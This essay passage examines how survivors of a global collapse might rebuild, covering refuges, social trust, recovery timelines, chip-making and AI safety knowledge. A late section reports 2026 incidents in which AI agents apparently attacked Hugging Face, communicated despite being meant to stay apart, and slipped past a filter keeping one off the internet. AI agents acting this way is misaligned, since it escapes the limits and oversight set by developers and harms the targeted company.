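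Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, looked for places where an industrial society might keep going. They applied Xia's estimated losses to 38 island nations. In the worst case, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could still supply 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, enough to live on without losing weight. By the preprint's figures, some of which changed slightly in peer review, Australia could feed 85 million people besides its own population, and New Zealand another four million. Boyd and Wilson then compared the islands on 13 indicators, such as energy supply, education and political stability, and ranked Australia first, New Zealand second and Iceland third.

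*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents about which places could withstand different global disasters. Australia came up most often. For disasters that block sunlight, the next best places were Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand, with Uruguay and Chile also well placed. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Boyd is a co-author, and Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand.

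### Whether democracies would suffer most

OscarD takes MacAskill and Beckstead to claim that a catastrophe would destroy democracies disproportionately. He replies that the United States and Europe would suffer terribly, but so would China, Russia and much of Africa and the Middle East. He expects Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa to suffer least, and these places are unusually democratic.

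The modelling mostly supports him. In the worst case, the United States, France, Russia and China each lose about 99% of their food, so the famine would ruin democracies and dictatorships alike. A smaller nuclear winter would hurt the rich democracies less than the dictatorships. With 27 million tonnes of soot, and if people ate half the grain that now feeds animals, the food supply would fall by about a third in the United States, 60% in China and 81% in Russia, but rise by 28% in France. These figures leave out bomb damage, which would be enormous in the countries that fought.

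But neither MacAskill's argument nor Beckstead's depends on democracies suffering more than other countries. MacAskill's reroll argument would hold even if most dictatorships fell too, and Beckstead worries mainly about disasters that strike particularly important areas.

Comparing countries also leaves out how many survivors each would have. India is not a target in the worst war that Xia's team modelled, and it loses about 65% of its food instead of 99%. If a third of its 1.4 billion people survived, it would have about 470 million people, compared with about 33 million in Australia and New Zealand today. Our World in Data counts Indians among those who have lost democratic rights, so most survivors might live outside democracies even if the best-fed countries were democratic. This matters less if a small industrial country comes to dominate the rest, which is why OscarD cares most about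 who reindustrializes first.

Australia and New Zealand are far from certain to keep their industry. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't come through with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel, along with tyres, lubricating oil, electronics and many spare parts. Food travels almost entirely by road. They think that without shipping the country could fall back to something like 18th-century farming, from which it would be much harder to recover. They recall that a 1980s New Zealand study asked whether government control would be possible, or appropriate, in such conditions.

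They describe the worst case, in which trade stops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand's crops, also treats a complete end to trade, even with Australia, as the worst case. Two friendly countries with undamaged ports would have good reason to keep trading, but might not have the fuel.

Australia could also face a terrible choice over whether to let refugees in. Boyd and Wilson note that refugees or invaders could reach it through South East Asia, and that its alliance with the United States might make it a target. It would have food for 85 million extra people while billions starved to its north. A government that turned the boats away might keep its elections and courts, but its citizens would have to get used to watching strangers die. A government that let everyone in could run out of food or lose control. Either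 way, the survivors might be less impartial than Australians are now, even if Australia stayed a democracy.

A pandemic would select survivors differently. Jehn and colleagues find that the countries best placed to withstand one are remote or have good health systems, little corruption and high public trust. Their candidates include Scandinavia, Canada, Switzerland, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 indices into a score from 0 to 1, and gives Australia 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. During COVID-19, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere, and the more democratic islands were better at keeping the virus out.

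All these countries are democracies, so a pandemic seems even less likely than a nuclear war to harm democracies most. But this evidence comes from a disease that killed fewer than one person in a hundred. If a disease killed most of the people it infected, hospitals would soon fail, and distance would probably matter much more than good government. Jehn and colleagues say that subsistence farmers and small remote communities may also withstand pandemics well.

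A worldwide loss of electricity would favour still other places, especially regions where farmers use little fertilizer or machinery. Jehn and colleagues still rate Australia and New Zealand highly, provided both countries can keep trading. They add that China and Brazil also have many of the right features if a stable democracy isn't required, and that Cuba, a one-party state, has already coped with limited trade and shortages of fuel and fertilizer.

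### Ruthless and cooperative survivors

OscarD finds it plausible that ruthless people within each country would be more likely to survive at first, because they would loot food. But over several years, he thinks communities that cooperate unusually well might outlast lone gunmen. He leans towards the cooperators but isn't sure.

Sociologists who study floods and earthquakes have found that looting is rarer than most people expect and that strangers often help one another. But in those disasters aid usually arrives within days, and long hunger affects people differently. In 1944 and 1945 the physiologist Ancel Keys gave 36 volunteers in Minnesota about half their normal food for 24 weeks. They became irritable and withdrawn, lost interest in other people, and thought about food most of the time. These men were conscientious objectors who had volunteered in order to help famine victims, and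 they knew when the experiment would end. People in a nuclear winter would have less food and would not know when their hunger would end.

Groups can also be both cooperative and ruthless. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated small groups over thousands of generations. Each person was either generous or selfish towards their own group, and either tolerant or hostile towards outsiders. Neither generosity nor hostility did well alone, but the two could spread together because groups of generous, hostile people won wars. The simulation only shows that this could have happened among prehistoric foragers, but survivors of a collapse might face similar conditions, with many small groups, few laws between them and not enough food.

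The Iroquois, one of OscarD's four independent inventors of democracy, seem to have behaved much as the simulation suggests. In the 1630s and 1640s, smallpox and other diseases from Europe killed perhaps half of them. Their participatory government survived, and the league's council kept the peace among its five nations, but they became much more violent towards outsiders. They attacked their neighbours to take captives who could replace the dead, adopted many of them and tortured others to death. By 1650 they had destroyed the Huron confederacy. The epidemics were not the only reason for the attacks, since the Iroquois also wanted furs to trade for guns.

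### What researchers have measured

There is good evidence that war makes people more cooperative with their neighbours. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies with data from more than 40 countries. Many compared people who had suffered violence, or whose families had, with similar people nearby who had not. The victims tended to join more local groups, participate more in politics and share more in experimental games.

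The violence may not have caused the difference, because armies might target people who were already leaders. A study in northern Uganda avoided much of this problem. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, abducted boys and young men there more or less at random when it raided villages. Christopher Blattman found that those who came back were more likely to vote and to become community leaders than those the rebels had not taken. He attributed this largely to the violence they had witnessed.

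The extra cooperation may not extend beyond the group, though. Bauer and colleagues found some signs that violence strengthens loyalty to one's own side, which would not necessarily make peace with others more likely. In Tajikistan, Alessandra Cassar and colleagues (2013) found that people who had suffered in the civil war trusted even others in their own community less, probably because neighbours had fought on opposite sides.

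All these wars also took place in countries where most people survived, and most of the researchers arrived after the fighting had ended. Foreign governments and charities often paid for the rebuilding. So we can learn from the studies about how people behave after a war in a country that still functions, but much less about how they would behave if the country itself had collapsed.

Disease seems to have had a worse effect on trust. *Epidemics and trust* (Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, 2021) used a long-running American survey that asks whether most people can be trusted. It compared descendants of immigrants who left home before the 1918 influenza with descendants of those who left after it. For each additional death per thousand people in the country of origin, trust was about 1.4 percentage points lower among descendants of those who left after the pandemic. If this is right, the pandemic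 made people more suspicious for several generations.

The estimate depends on a fairly small number of countries, and people who emigrate may be unusual. The First World War was also killing people in many of those countries, so the two effects are hard to separate. Nor can the figure sensibly be extended to a collapse. If 900 people in every thousand died, the formula would give a fall in trust of 1,260 percentage points, which is impossible, so the relationship must change at some level of mortality.

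The war studies and the influenza study are compatible because they measure different things. Helping at a village meeting requires trust in people one knows, while the American survey measures trust in people in general. A disaster could increase the first kind of trust and reduce the second. Survivors might then be good at running a farm or a militia together but bad at making treaties, which matter more when the danger is an arms race.

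Some evidence suggests that hardship also makes people stricter. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand, Raver and colleagues, 2011) surveyed about 6,800 people in 33 nations on how clear their country's social rules were and how strongly others reacted when somebody broke them. "Tight" nations, with strong rules, included Pakistan and Malaysia, while Ukraine and the Netherlands were among the "loose" ones. Tight nations had usually faced more dangers, such as natural disasters, disease, food shortages and threats to their territory. They were more likely to have autocratic governments and restricted media.

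This is a comparison of countries at one time, so it can't show that danger made them strict. Poverty, religion or the government itself might explain both the strictness and the autocracy. Israel, which has fought many wars, was one of the loosest nations. The theory is still plausible, because people in danger need to coordinate more, and Jehn and colleagues report that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises.

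Strict rules might help a small community survive, but they could outlast the danger and leave a society less open to dissent.

### What past catastrophes did to government

Serfdom faded in western Europe after the Black Death and hardened in much of the east, but neither change followed automatically from the shortage of workers. English landowners tried to stop survivors from asking for higher pay, and in 1351 Parliament passed a law capping wages at their pre-plague level. The law worked badly because landowners who needed workers quietly paid more than it allowed. The Peasants' Revolt of 1381 also failed, yet by 1500 very few serfs were left in England.

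In Poland and much of eastern Germany, lords bound peasants more tightly to the land during the 15th and 16th centuries, and Russia completed the process in 1649. The economist Evsey Domar (1970) explained why scarce labour can lead to either freedom or serfdom. When land is plentiful and workers are few, free workers can demand high wages, but landowners also have more reason to stop them from leaving. The result depends on who has more power. The historian Robert Brenner (1976) argued that western villagers were better organized and could resist their lords. Other historians emphasize the growing market for eastern grain, which gave lords a reason to want forced labour. Serfdom tightened in the east long after the plague, which suggests that the plague was at most one cause among several.

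A collapse would create the same conditions on a much larger scale once the climate recovered, leaving much empty land and very few people to work it. On Domar's argument, nobody could predict from that alone whether survivors would be free farmers or serfs. It would depend on whether ordinary people kept their weapons, their local councils and somewhere to escape to.

The plague also led townspeople to murder Jews in hundreds of places across the German lands and beyond, because many Christians believed that Jews had poisoned the wells. In Strasbourg they burned hundreds in February 1349, before the plague had even reached the city. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found that German towns that had attacked Jews during the Black Death were about six times as likely to do so in the 1920s, and gave the Nazi party more votes in 1928. Some of those towns may have been more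 hostile to Jews before the plague, so it may have exposed this hatred rather than created it. In either case, the hatred lasted nearly six hundred years, longer than most people expect a recovery to take.

*Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) compared plague deaths and attacks on Jews city by city, and found that the cities with the highest death rates were less likely to persecute Jews. Attacks were also rarer where Jews played an important part in the economy. The paper suggests that people who had lost so much needed their Jewish neighbours' skills and capital. Survivors of a severe collapse might likewise need each other too much to look for scapegoats, but the cities in this study were very different from a ruined world.

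Much of the damage from the First World War came after it ended. The war broke up four empires and left a dozen or so new democracies in central and eastern Europe, but Czechoslovakia was almost the only one still democratic at the start of 1938. Colin Rust, commenting on the GiveWell post, recalled that by some measures world trade took most of the century to return to its pre-war level. Kristian Blickle (2020), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that German cities where more people had died of influenza in 1918 later gave more votes to the extreme right, though he could show only a correlation.

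*Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) counted clubs and associations, such as choirs and gymnastics societies, in 229 German towns. People joined the Nazi party faster in towns with more clubs, because friends recruited friends. The clubs made no such difference in German states with more stable governments. The war studies count membership of local groups as a good result, but such membership can support a democracy or help to destroy one, depending on what its leaders do.

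West Germany and Japan lost millions of people and much of their industry in the Second World War. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate that Japan lost about 30% of its industrial capacity but about 80% of its production. Yet within a decade both countries were rebuilding as stable democracies, and they were soon richer than before the war. Both have had elected governments ever since.

They had a great deal of outside help. American troops occupied both countries, American officials drafted Japan's new constitution, and the United States sent western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan. The Soviet Union occupied eastern Germany and set up a dictatorship that lasted 40 years. East and West Germans had shared the same language, schools and recent history, so the difference between their governments came almost entirely from which army had arrived. If a collapse is similar, the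 politics of the rebuilt world will depend less on what most survivors want than on who is strongest when the rebuilding starts, which could be a country like Australia or a warlord who controls the last working refinery.

None of these disasters destroyed a civilization, but the Late Bronze Age collapse did, in part of the world. Around 1200 BC, cities and palaces burned across Greece, Anatolia and the Levant, and trade between them shrank. In Greece, the palace kingdoms disappeared, the population fell sharply and people lost the use of writing for about four centuries. When cities grew again, without palace rulers, many were small self-governing states. In 508 BC, about 700 years after the collapse, Athens began the reforms that made it a democracy.

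This may be history's best example of a restart with better institutions than before, at least for free men. It is hard to imagine the assembly at Athens developing inside a palace kingdom whose clerks counted every sheep. But the same collapse had different results elsewhere. The Hittite empire vanished, and the Phoenicians became rich traders. Assyria lost much of its territory but recovered and built an empire notorious for its cruelty and for deporting whole peoples. It was by far the strongest state in the region for much of the next few centuries, and it conquered Phoenicia's cities. Anyone judging the restart in 700 BC would probably have looked at Assyria rather than Athens.

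Greece also had 700 years to improve, whereas a society that copied old machines might develop advanced AI while it still resembled Assyria.

### How far this carries over to a worldwide collapse

A loss of 90% of the population would be far beyond any of the past disasters in Beckstead's GiveWell post, and he saw no close precedent even for much smaller losses. The Black Death comes closest in scale, but it left fields, animals and tools intact, so the survivors were better fed than their parents. After a nuclear war, the food supply would fall along with the population, and for the first few years survivors would have no surplus land to bargain over.

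The Americas after 1492 are a closer match in death toll. By some estimates, disease, war and forced labour had killed about 90% of the native population by 1600. In Peru, where workers had become scarce, the Spanish made native communities send men to the silver mines, a system that lasted until 1812. But the conquerors came from a continent that had not collapsed, and they chose the new institutions. The case is therefore evidence of what strong outsiders may do to a collapsed society, which could be relevant if a few countries kept their industry and the rest didn't, but not of what survivors would build on their own.

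Almost all the measured effects of disaster also come from places that had intact neighbours, and often an outside power that sent food or soldiers. Without outsiders, a society might recover more slowly, or nobody might be in a position to impose a dictatorship on it. In the Ugandan, Iroquois and German cases, which are very different from one another, people kept cooperating with those they counted as their own. The cases differed in whom people counted and what they were willing to do to everyone else.

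## Whether advanced AI would be developed again, and how soon

A rebuilt civilization might never build advanced AI, might build it only after thousands of years, or might build it within a few generations using what the old world left behind. Whether and when it does so matters because a society less trusting or more authoritarian than ours could do lasting damage if it built advanced AI.

A civilization that never built advanced AI would avoid its dangers, including a machine taking control or a ruler using one to make a constitution permanent. But it would also lose whatever AI might have done for medicine, wealth and science, and perhaps any chance of settling other star systems. It would stay exposed to asteroids and supervolcanoes. In his GiveWell post, Beckstead notes that even a low rate of natural extinction could matter if a stall lasted long enough, and that space settlement or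 advanced AI would probably reduce that rate.

Whether this would be a good trade depends on how well AI would otherwise go. Suppose a future in which people handle AI well is worth 100, one in which they handle it badly is worth 0, and one without AI is worth 5. Building AI is then the better bet if the chance of handling it well is above 5%. Someone who cares little about settling space, and values a future without AI at 60, would want that chance to be above 60%.

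If advanced AI took a long time to be redeveloped, values would be more likely to have recovered from the collapse before it arrived. But survivors' descendants would also have had more time to forget today's ideas.

### Whether technology is bound to return

David Christian's four world zones are good evidence that farming, cities and states would return, but poor evidence about industry, which arose independently only once. Joel Mokyr told Beckstead that Europe's scientific culture was unusual in questioning authority, hoping to find general laws behind natural events, and wanting to put discoveries to practical use. If he is right that digital computers depended on that culture, then AI depended on it too.

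Industrialization began only once, but that doesn't settle whether a rebuilt civilization would industrialize. After Britain industrialized, other countries copied it before they had time to industrialize independently, so we would see a single beginning even if several places had been close. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik writes that China and Europe were both on the verge of industrial revolutions in the early 1800s, and that they had invented printing separately. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery some 900 years ago, though its growth stalled in the 13th century. Economic historians still argue about whether such cases came close to industrializing or lacked something essential.

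Survivors would have an easier task than the first industrialists, because they would know what to aim for. Even so, people sometimes lose a skill while they can still see examples of it. The Torres Islanders of the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans lived among Roman concrete buildings for centuries without being able to make anything like them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich compares teaching to photocopying, because most copies are slightly worse than the original. A large population still produces a few pupils who surpass their teachers, but a small one may not.

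Printed books reduce this danger. Luisa Rodriguez, whose research on stagnation after collapse OscarD cites, counted about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She expected survivors to relearn the basics from the books, but not all the tacit knowledge that medicine and science require.

Tomasik's argument that war forces states to improve their weapons also works better for copying technology than for inventing it. Rivalry alone was not enough to produce an industrial revolution, since farming states fought one another for thousands of years without one. But a ruler who has seen a picture of a bomber, and fears that his neighbour has seen it too, has a strong reason to pay for engineers. I therefore think Christian and Tomasik have the stronger argument about the return of known technology.

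Mokyr's point matters again at the frontier of AI research. If the collapse came before anyone had built AI that exceeds human abilities, survivors could learn from the old books only what we had already discovered, and they would have to do the remaining research themselves. If it came afterwards, they would only need to follow instructions.

### How long recovery might take

Estimates of recovery time are hard to compare because they use different end points. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, a post about catastrophes that leave survivors, notes that recovery has no standard definition and proposes defining it as regaining the level of technology at which a civilization could cause its own collapse. Our civilization probably reached that level soon after 1945 and took about 75 more years to produce large language models. The estimates below also stop short of advanced AI, so some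 time must be added to each.

Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumes that about 100 people survive close together. He estimates that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled every quarter of a million years and the number of farmers every thousand years, while world output in the industrial era has doubled about every 15 years. At the farming rate, 100 people would become about 100 million after 20 doublings, or twenty thousand years. The rest of the recovery, through industrial growth, would be comparatively quick.

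His figure of twenty thousand years is therefore a cautious estimate for a tiny band of survivors and a poor guide to a larger group. If 80 million people survived, they would need fewer than seven doublings to reach eight billion, which would take under 7,000 years at the farming rate and much less if they kept some industry.

*How long until recovery after collapse*, a post by Florian Jehn from the same literature review as *Democratic Resilience*, also starts with hunter-gatherers. Jehn allows about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to go from early farming to a complex society, and 500 to go from there to the wealth of today's richest countries. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The estimate for the second stage has the best evidence, a study of 23 regional histories that followed a similar curve. The last stage has happened only once, and Jehn is unsure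 whether it would happen again. He also reports that prehistoric populations recovered faster if they had been through more declines, which suggests that a civilization with no experience of decline might recover more slowly.

Survivors who still farmed could skip the first stage, and those who kept their towns and schools could skip much of the second. The third can also go faster, as it did in China, which cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using technology that richer countries already had. Jehn expects a rebuilding society to lack that advantage. But it would have the designs, and would mainly lack a rich country to buy the machines from.

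Rodriguez started from the roughly 10,000 years between the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. She treated industrialization as an event with a constant chance of happening each year and an average wait of 10,000 years. On that model, industrialization would have a 90% chance of coming between 500 and 30,000 years after farming began. If we were lucky, and had only a 10% chance of industrializing as early as we did, the average wait would be about 90,000 years.

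She then estimated how much faster recovery would be than the original development. She thought leftover machines and depleted resources would together multiply the speed by 0.5 to 1.5, surviving knowledge by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and surviving institutions and culture by 5 to 10. A public dislike of technology might slow recovery by a tenth. Multiplying these factors makes recovery 3 to 90 times as fast, which gives 100 to 3,700 years on her main assumption, or 1,000 to 33,000 years if we were lucky the first time.

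The prospect of a quick recovery therefore depends almost entirely on the cultural factor, which she called very speculative. Without it, the main range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Even the longer waits are short compared with the typical time before a species like ours goes extinct naturally. Using the record of the whole human genus, she put the chance of recovering before a natural extinction at 97% or more. She wrote this in 2019 and 2020 and published it two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. By then she thought stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming might make farming difficult for a very long time.

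If she is right about culture, honest government, open argument and respect for evidence, which people fear a collapse would destroy, would also make recovery faster. Societies that recovered quickly would then tend to be those that had kept these values. The dangerous exception would be a dictatorship that recovered quickly without them by copying old designs efficiently.

OscarD's hope that survivors would remember democracy applies only to quick recoveries. After 5,000 years, people would be as distant in time from us as we are from the first pharaohs.

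### Whether there would be enough fuel

The usual objection to recovery is that we have already burned the easy fuel. Lewis Dartnell, author of *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, told 80,000 Hours that a second civilization would have to develop along a different path because we have already extracted the easily accessible oil. Heat is a bigger problem than electricity because smelting metal and making glass, cement and fertilizer all need a lot of it. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, Dartnell thinks people could "maybe" industrialize without fossil fuels, but with extreme difficulty. The best chance might be to burn wood for heat and make electricity from renewable sources.

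Hanson thinks used-up resources would matter little, because growth rates don't seem to depend much on how many resources a society has. Tomasik replies that resources may matter below some minimum, since an economy can't grow with none.

The objection is much stronger for oil than for coal. One open-pit mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, probably still holds around a billion tonnes of coal, more than half of what Britain mined between 1800 and 1850. Australia, which ranks first among the island refuges, is one of the world's largest coal exporters and gets much of its coal from open pits. Unless we burn that coal first, survivors there would have the fuel that started the Industrial Revolution close to the surface.

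Elsewhere, charcoal could replace coal in many uses. It burns cleanly enough for making iron, and Brazil still makes millions of tonnes of iron a year with it. But growing the wood takes a lot of land. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal used in England and Wales in 1850 would have needed a forest about one and a half times their combined area.

A small population would have far more land per person. Rodriguez cites a figure of about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year for the energy that supports an average European. A well-managed forest might yield 5 tonnes of dry wood per hectare each year, which contains about 25,000 kilowatt-hours of heat. At that rate, 80 million people could live at today's European level on about 130 million hectares, or some 3% of the world's present forest. Eight billion people would need nearly all the ice-free land on Earth. (These figures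 ignore the energy lost in making charcoal and hauling wood, which would be large.)

Wood could support the start of industry but not a heavily populated industrial world. Costly energy might also keep economic growth too slow to outpace population growth, the problem that kept most farming societies poor. Solar panels, nuclear power or large dams would remove the limit on energy, but building them takes industry. I think depleted fossil fuels are more likely to delay AI than to prevent it, though nobody has estimated the delay well.

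### What survivors could use

A finished AI system is much easier to run than to build. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of AI chip time. A single server with eight of those chips would need about 440 years to do the same. But the model's weights take up about 400 gigabytes in a compact format, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and one such server can run them. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, which a small hydroelectric turbine can supply. Thousands of people in many countries have copies of weights like these.

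If Australia still had electricity after the collapse, its engineers could within days be using AI models trained before it. The engineers might use these models to plan harvests or repair pumps, and perhaps to help rebuild the industry needed to train new ones. The models' capability would depend on when the collapse came and whether the developers of the best systems had let anyone else copy them.

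The machines would not last, however. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away, and some may lose data after a few years without power. Magnetic drives keep it longer, but their moving parts may seize. Capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and some equipment won't start without an online licence check, which would no longer work. Somebody would have to keep copying the weights to new drives, and most would probably be lost if the copying stopped for a few decades. Once the old machines had failed, a society would have to make its own computers to use any weights that survived.

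Papers and textbooks would last longer than the weights and might save more time. Researchers first built neural networks, the method behind today's AI, in the 1950s, then argued for about half a century over whether they were worth pursuing. Anyone who read one good textbook would know that they work, given enough data and computing power. The main ideas would fit in a small book. Warnings about AI's dangers may not survive alongside them, and readers may not understand the warnings that do.

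Survivors would also have good reason to search the old world's records. Historians would want to study a richer lost civilization, and investors could make fortunes by learning which technologies had been profitable, so people might decipher old drives that would otherwise be ignored. People who knew that AI had once been the most valuable industry on Earth might start work on it earlier than we did, and several countries might start at once.

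### Why chips would be the bottleneck

A rebuilt civilization that knew how AI works would still need the chips, whose production today depends on a handful of companies. The market-research firm TrendForce estimated that the Taiwanese company TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in mid-2025, and a common estimate is that it makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

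Almost all of this is in the northern hemisphere, where a nuclear winter would be worst. Neither Australia nor New Zealand makes advanced chips. Some engineers might survive, but Hanson points out that the value of a skill depends on what is nearby, so a nuclear engineer may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. A lithography expert's skills would likewise be worth nothing without pure silicon, special gases or spare mirrors.

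Hanson also stresses that specialization needs scale. A society of 30 million may be too small to spare tens of thousands of people for chip-making, plus everyone who supplies them. Chip-making is hard even for a very large country. China has 1.4 billion people, a huge budget for chips and some former ASML engineers, yet by the end of 2025 it had reportedly built only a prototype EUV machine.

A rebuilt civilization could start developing advanced AI without the most advanced chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a large language model it announced in 2020, on chips that TSMC had made without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Older chips use more electricity and cost more for the same work, and making them still takes machines that only ASML and two Japanese companies sell in quantity. Even so, survivors would only have to recreate roughly the chip industry of the 2010s, which is much easier than recreating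 today's. I expect the need to rebuild chipmaking would add decades to a recovery that was otherwise going well, and perhaps centuries if the population stayed small.

These limits make a return within one lifetime unlikely after a worldwide collapse, unless an industrial country survives nearly intact. A return within a few centuries seems quite possible to me if survivors keep their farms, schools and books. If they lose all three, the estimates in thousands of years are more relevant.

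### Whether a society could choose to abstain

Survivors who blamed AI for the collapse might decide never to build it again. Japan came close to doing this with guns. Portuguese traders brought them in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese warlords were using them by the thousand. After the Tokugawa family took control in the early 17th century, its government licensed the gunsmiths, and production shrank. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described this as a society choosing to give up a better weapon. Later historians found that villagers kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals off crops, so it may be more accurate to say that Japan stopped improving them.

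Japan's restraint lasted more than 200 years because one government controlled the whole country and faced no serious foreign threat, and because the ruling class had built its status around the sword. It ended after American warships arrived in 1853 with guns that Japan couldn't match. About 50 years later, Japan's modern navy destroyed a Russian fleet.

Governments agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made much use of them, and the ban has largely held. Rodriguez noted that armies could instead use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A weapon is easier to give up when there is a good substitute and it would not have decided a war, and neither is likely to be true of advanced AI.

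Rodriguez argued that a refusal of technology would have to cover every group of survivors and last indefinitely, since any group that broke it would gain an advantage. She doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide ban without advanced weapons and surveillance. Refusing only AI would be easier than refusing all technology, because a society could keep its tractors, vaccines and radios.

The difficulty of making chips would also help a ban on advanced AI last. Any skilled smith in 17th-century Japan could make a gun, but training a large AI system takes a huge supply of chips from factories that are hard to hide. If the only chip factory in the rebuilt world belonged to a country that feared AI, its government could refuse to make the chips needed to train it. That would work until another country built a factory, as Japan's policy worked until foreign warships arrived. Such a ban would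 more likely delay AI for a long time than prevent it permanently. For the ban to last thousands of years, an authority would have to monitor every government on Earth throughout, and such an authority would itself be a form of lock-in.

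## What knowledge of AI and its dangers would survive

If a rebuilt society developed advanced AI, its people would need to know how to keep it under control. They could inherit from us at most what we know about this, and so far we know much more about making AI systems capable than about making them safe.

### What people know today

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. First, they train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Then people or other AI models score its answers, and further training makes it produce more answers like those that scored well. This second stage teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Developers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback when people do the scoring. Before a release, testers try to make the model misbehave. After release, separate programs detect and block harmful requests.

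Researchers also study the numbers inside models to learn how they reach their answers, but nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from its weights. Developers therefore judge a model mainly by its behavior in tests, which may not show what it would do in a situation nobody thought to test.

Anyone can read about the main AI methods online. The leading companies publish long safety reports on their models but withhold most of their training data, their exact recipes and much of their monitoring software. A lot of practical experience, such as which warning signs usually turn out to be harmless, exists only in conversations and people's memories.

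*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counted about 600 people worldwide working full time on technical AI safety. The count may be low, and the field has probably grown since. If a collapse killed nine in ten people at random, about 60 of those 600 would survive. Fewer would probably survive a nuclear war, because so many of them live around San Francisco and London.

### How well the present world is coping

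In 2015, Beckstead guessed that the world on its current path would be reasonably well prepared for extinction-level dangers. The events of 2026 are a partial test of that guess, at least for AI.

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI concluded this on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

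OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, another agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet, and the company said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models. Reuters relayed a report that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

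Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that everyone should slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. But Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026).

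Beckstead's guess looks generous given all this. A company is not well prepared for much more capable systems if it learns what its current ones have done only after the victim announces it. In their favour, the companies stopped work at some cost to themselves, and OpenAI let outsiders investigate and publish what they found. Engineers working for a secretive dictatorship might have hidden the episode.

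The worse we prepare for advanced AI, the less a rebuilt civilization would have to do to be as well placed as we are. Poor preparation also affects what knowledge a collapse would destroy. Beckstead expected much of the preparation to become easier as the technology came closer, and developers have learned a good deal in the past few months about how groups of agents misbehave. Few of those lessons are in printed books yet, so a collapse in the next few years would probably destroy the most useful knowledge first.

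### How a working skill disappears

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that a society can lose a technology it once had. They held that if people stop designing nuclear weapons and train no successors, the weapons will in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wants them again will have to reinvent much of the technology instead of copying it.

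The argument depends on tacit knowledge, which is lost when the people who have it die, unless they have taught someone in person. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a contrast between this and explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so can store and copy.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from attempts to copy the first atomic bombs. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article about their research, they recall that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had scientists who had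 worked on the original. Decades later, American weapons designers told the two researchers that computer programs of up to a million lines had not replaced human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers.

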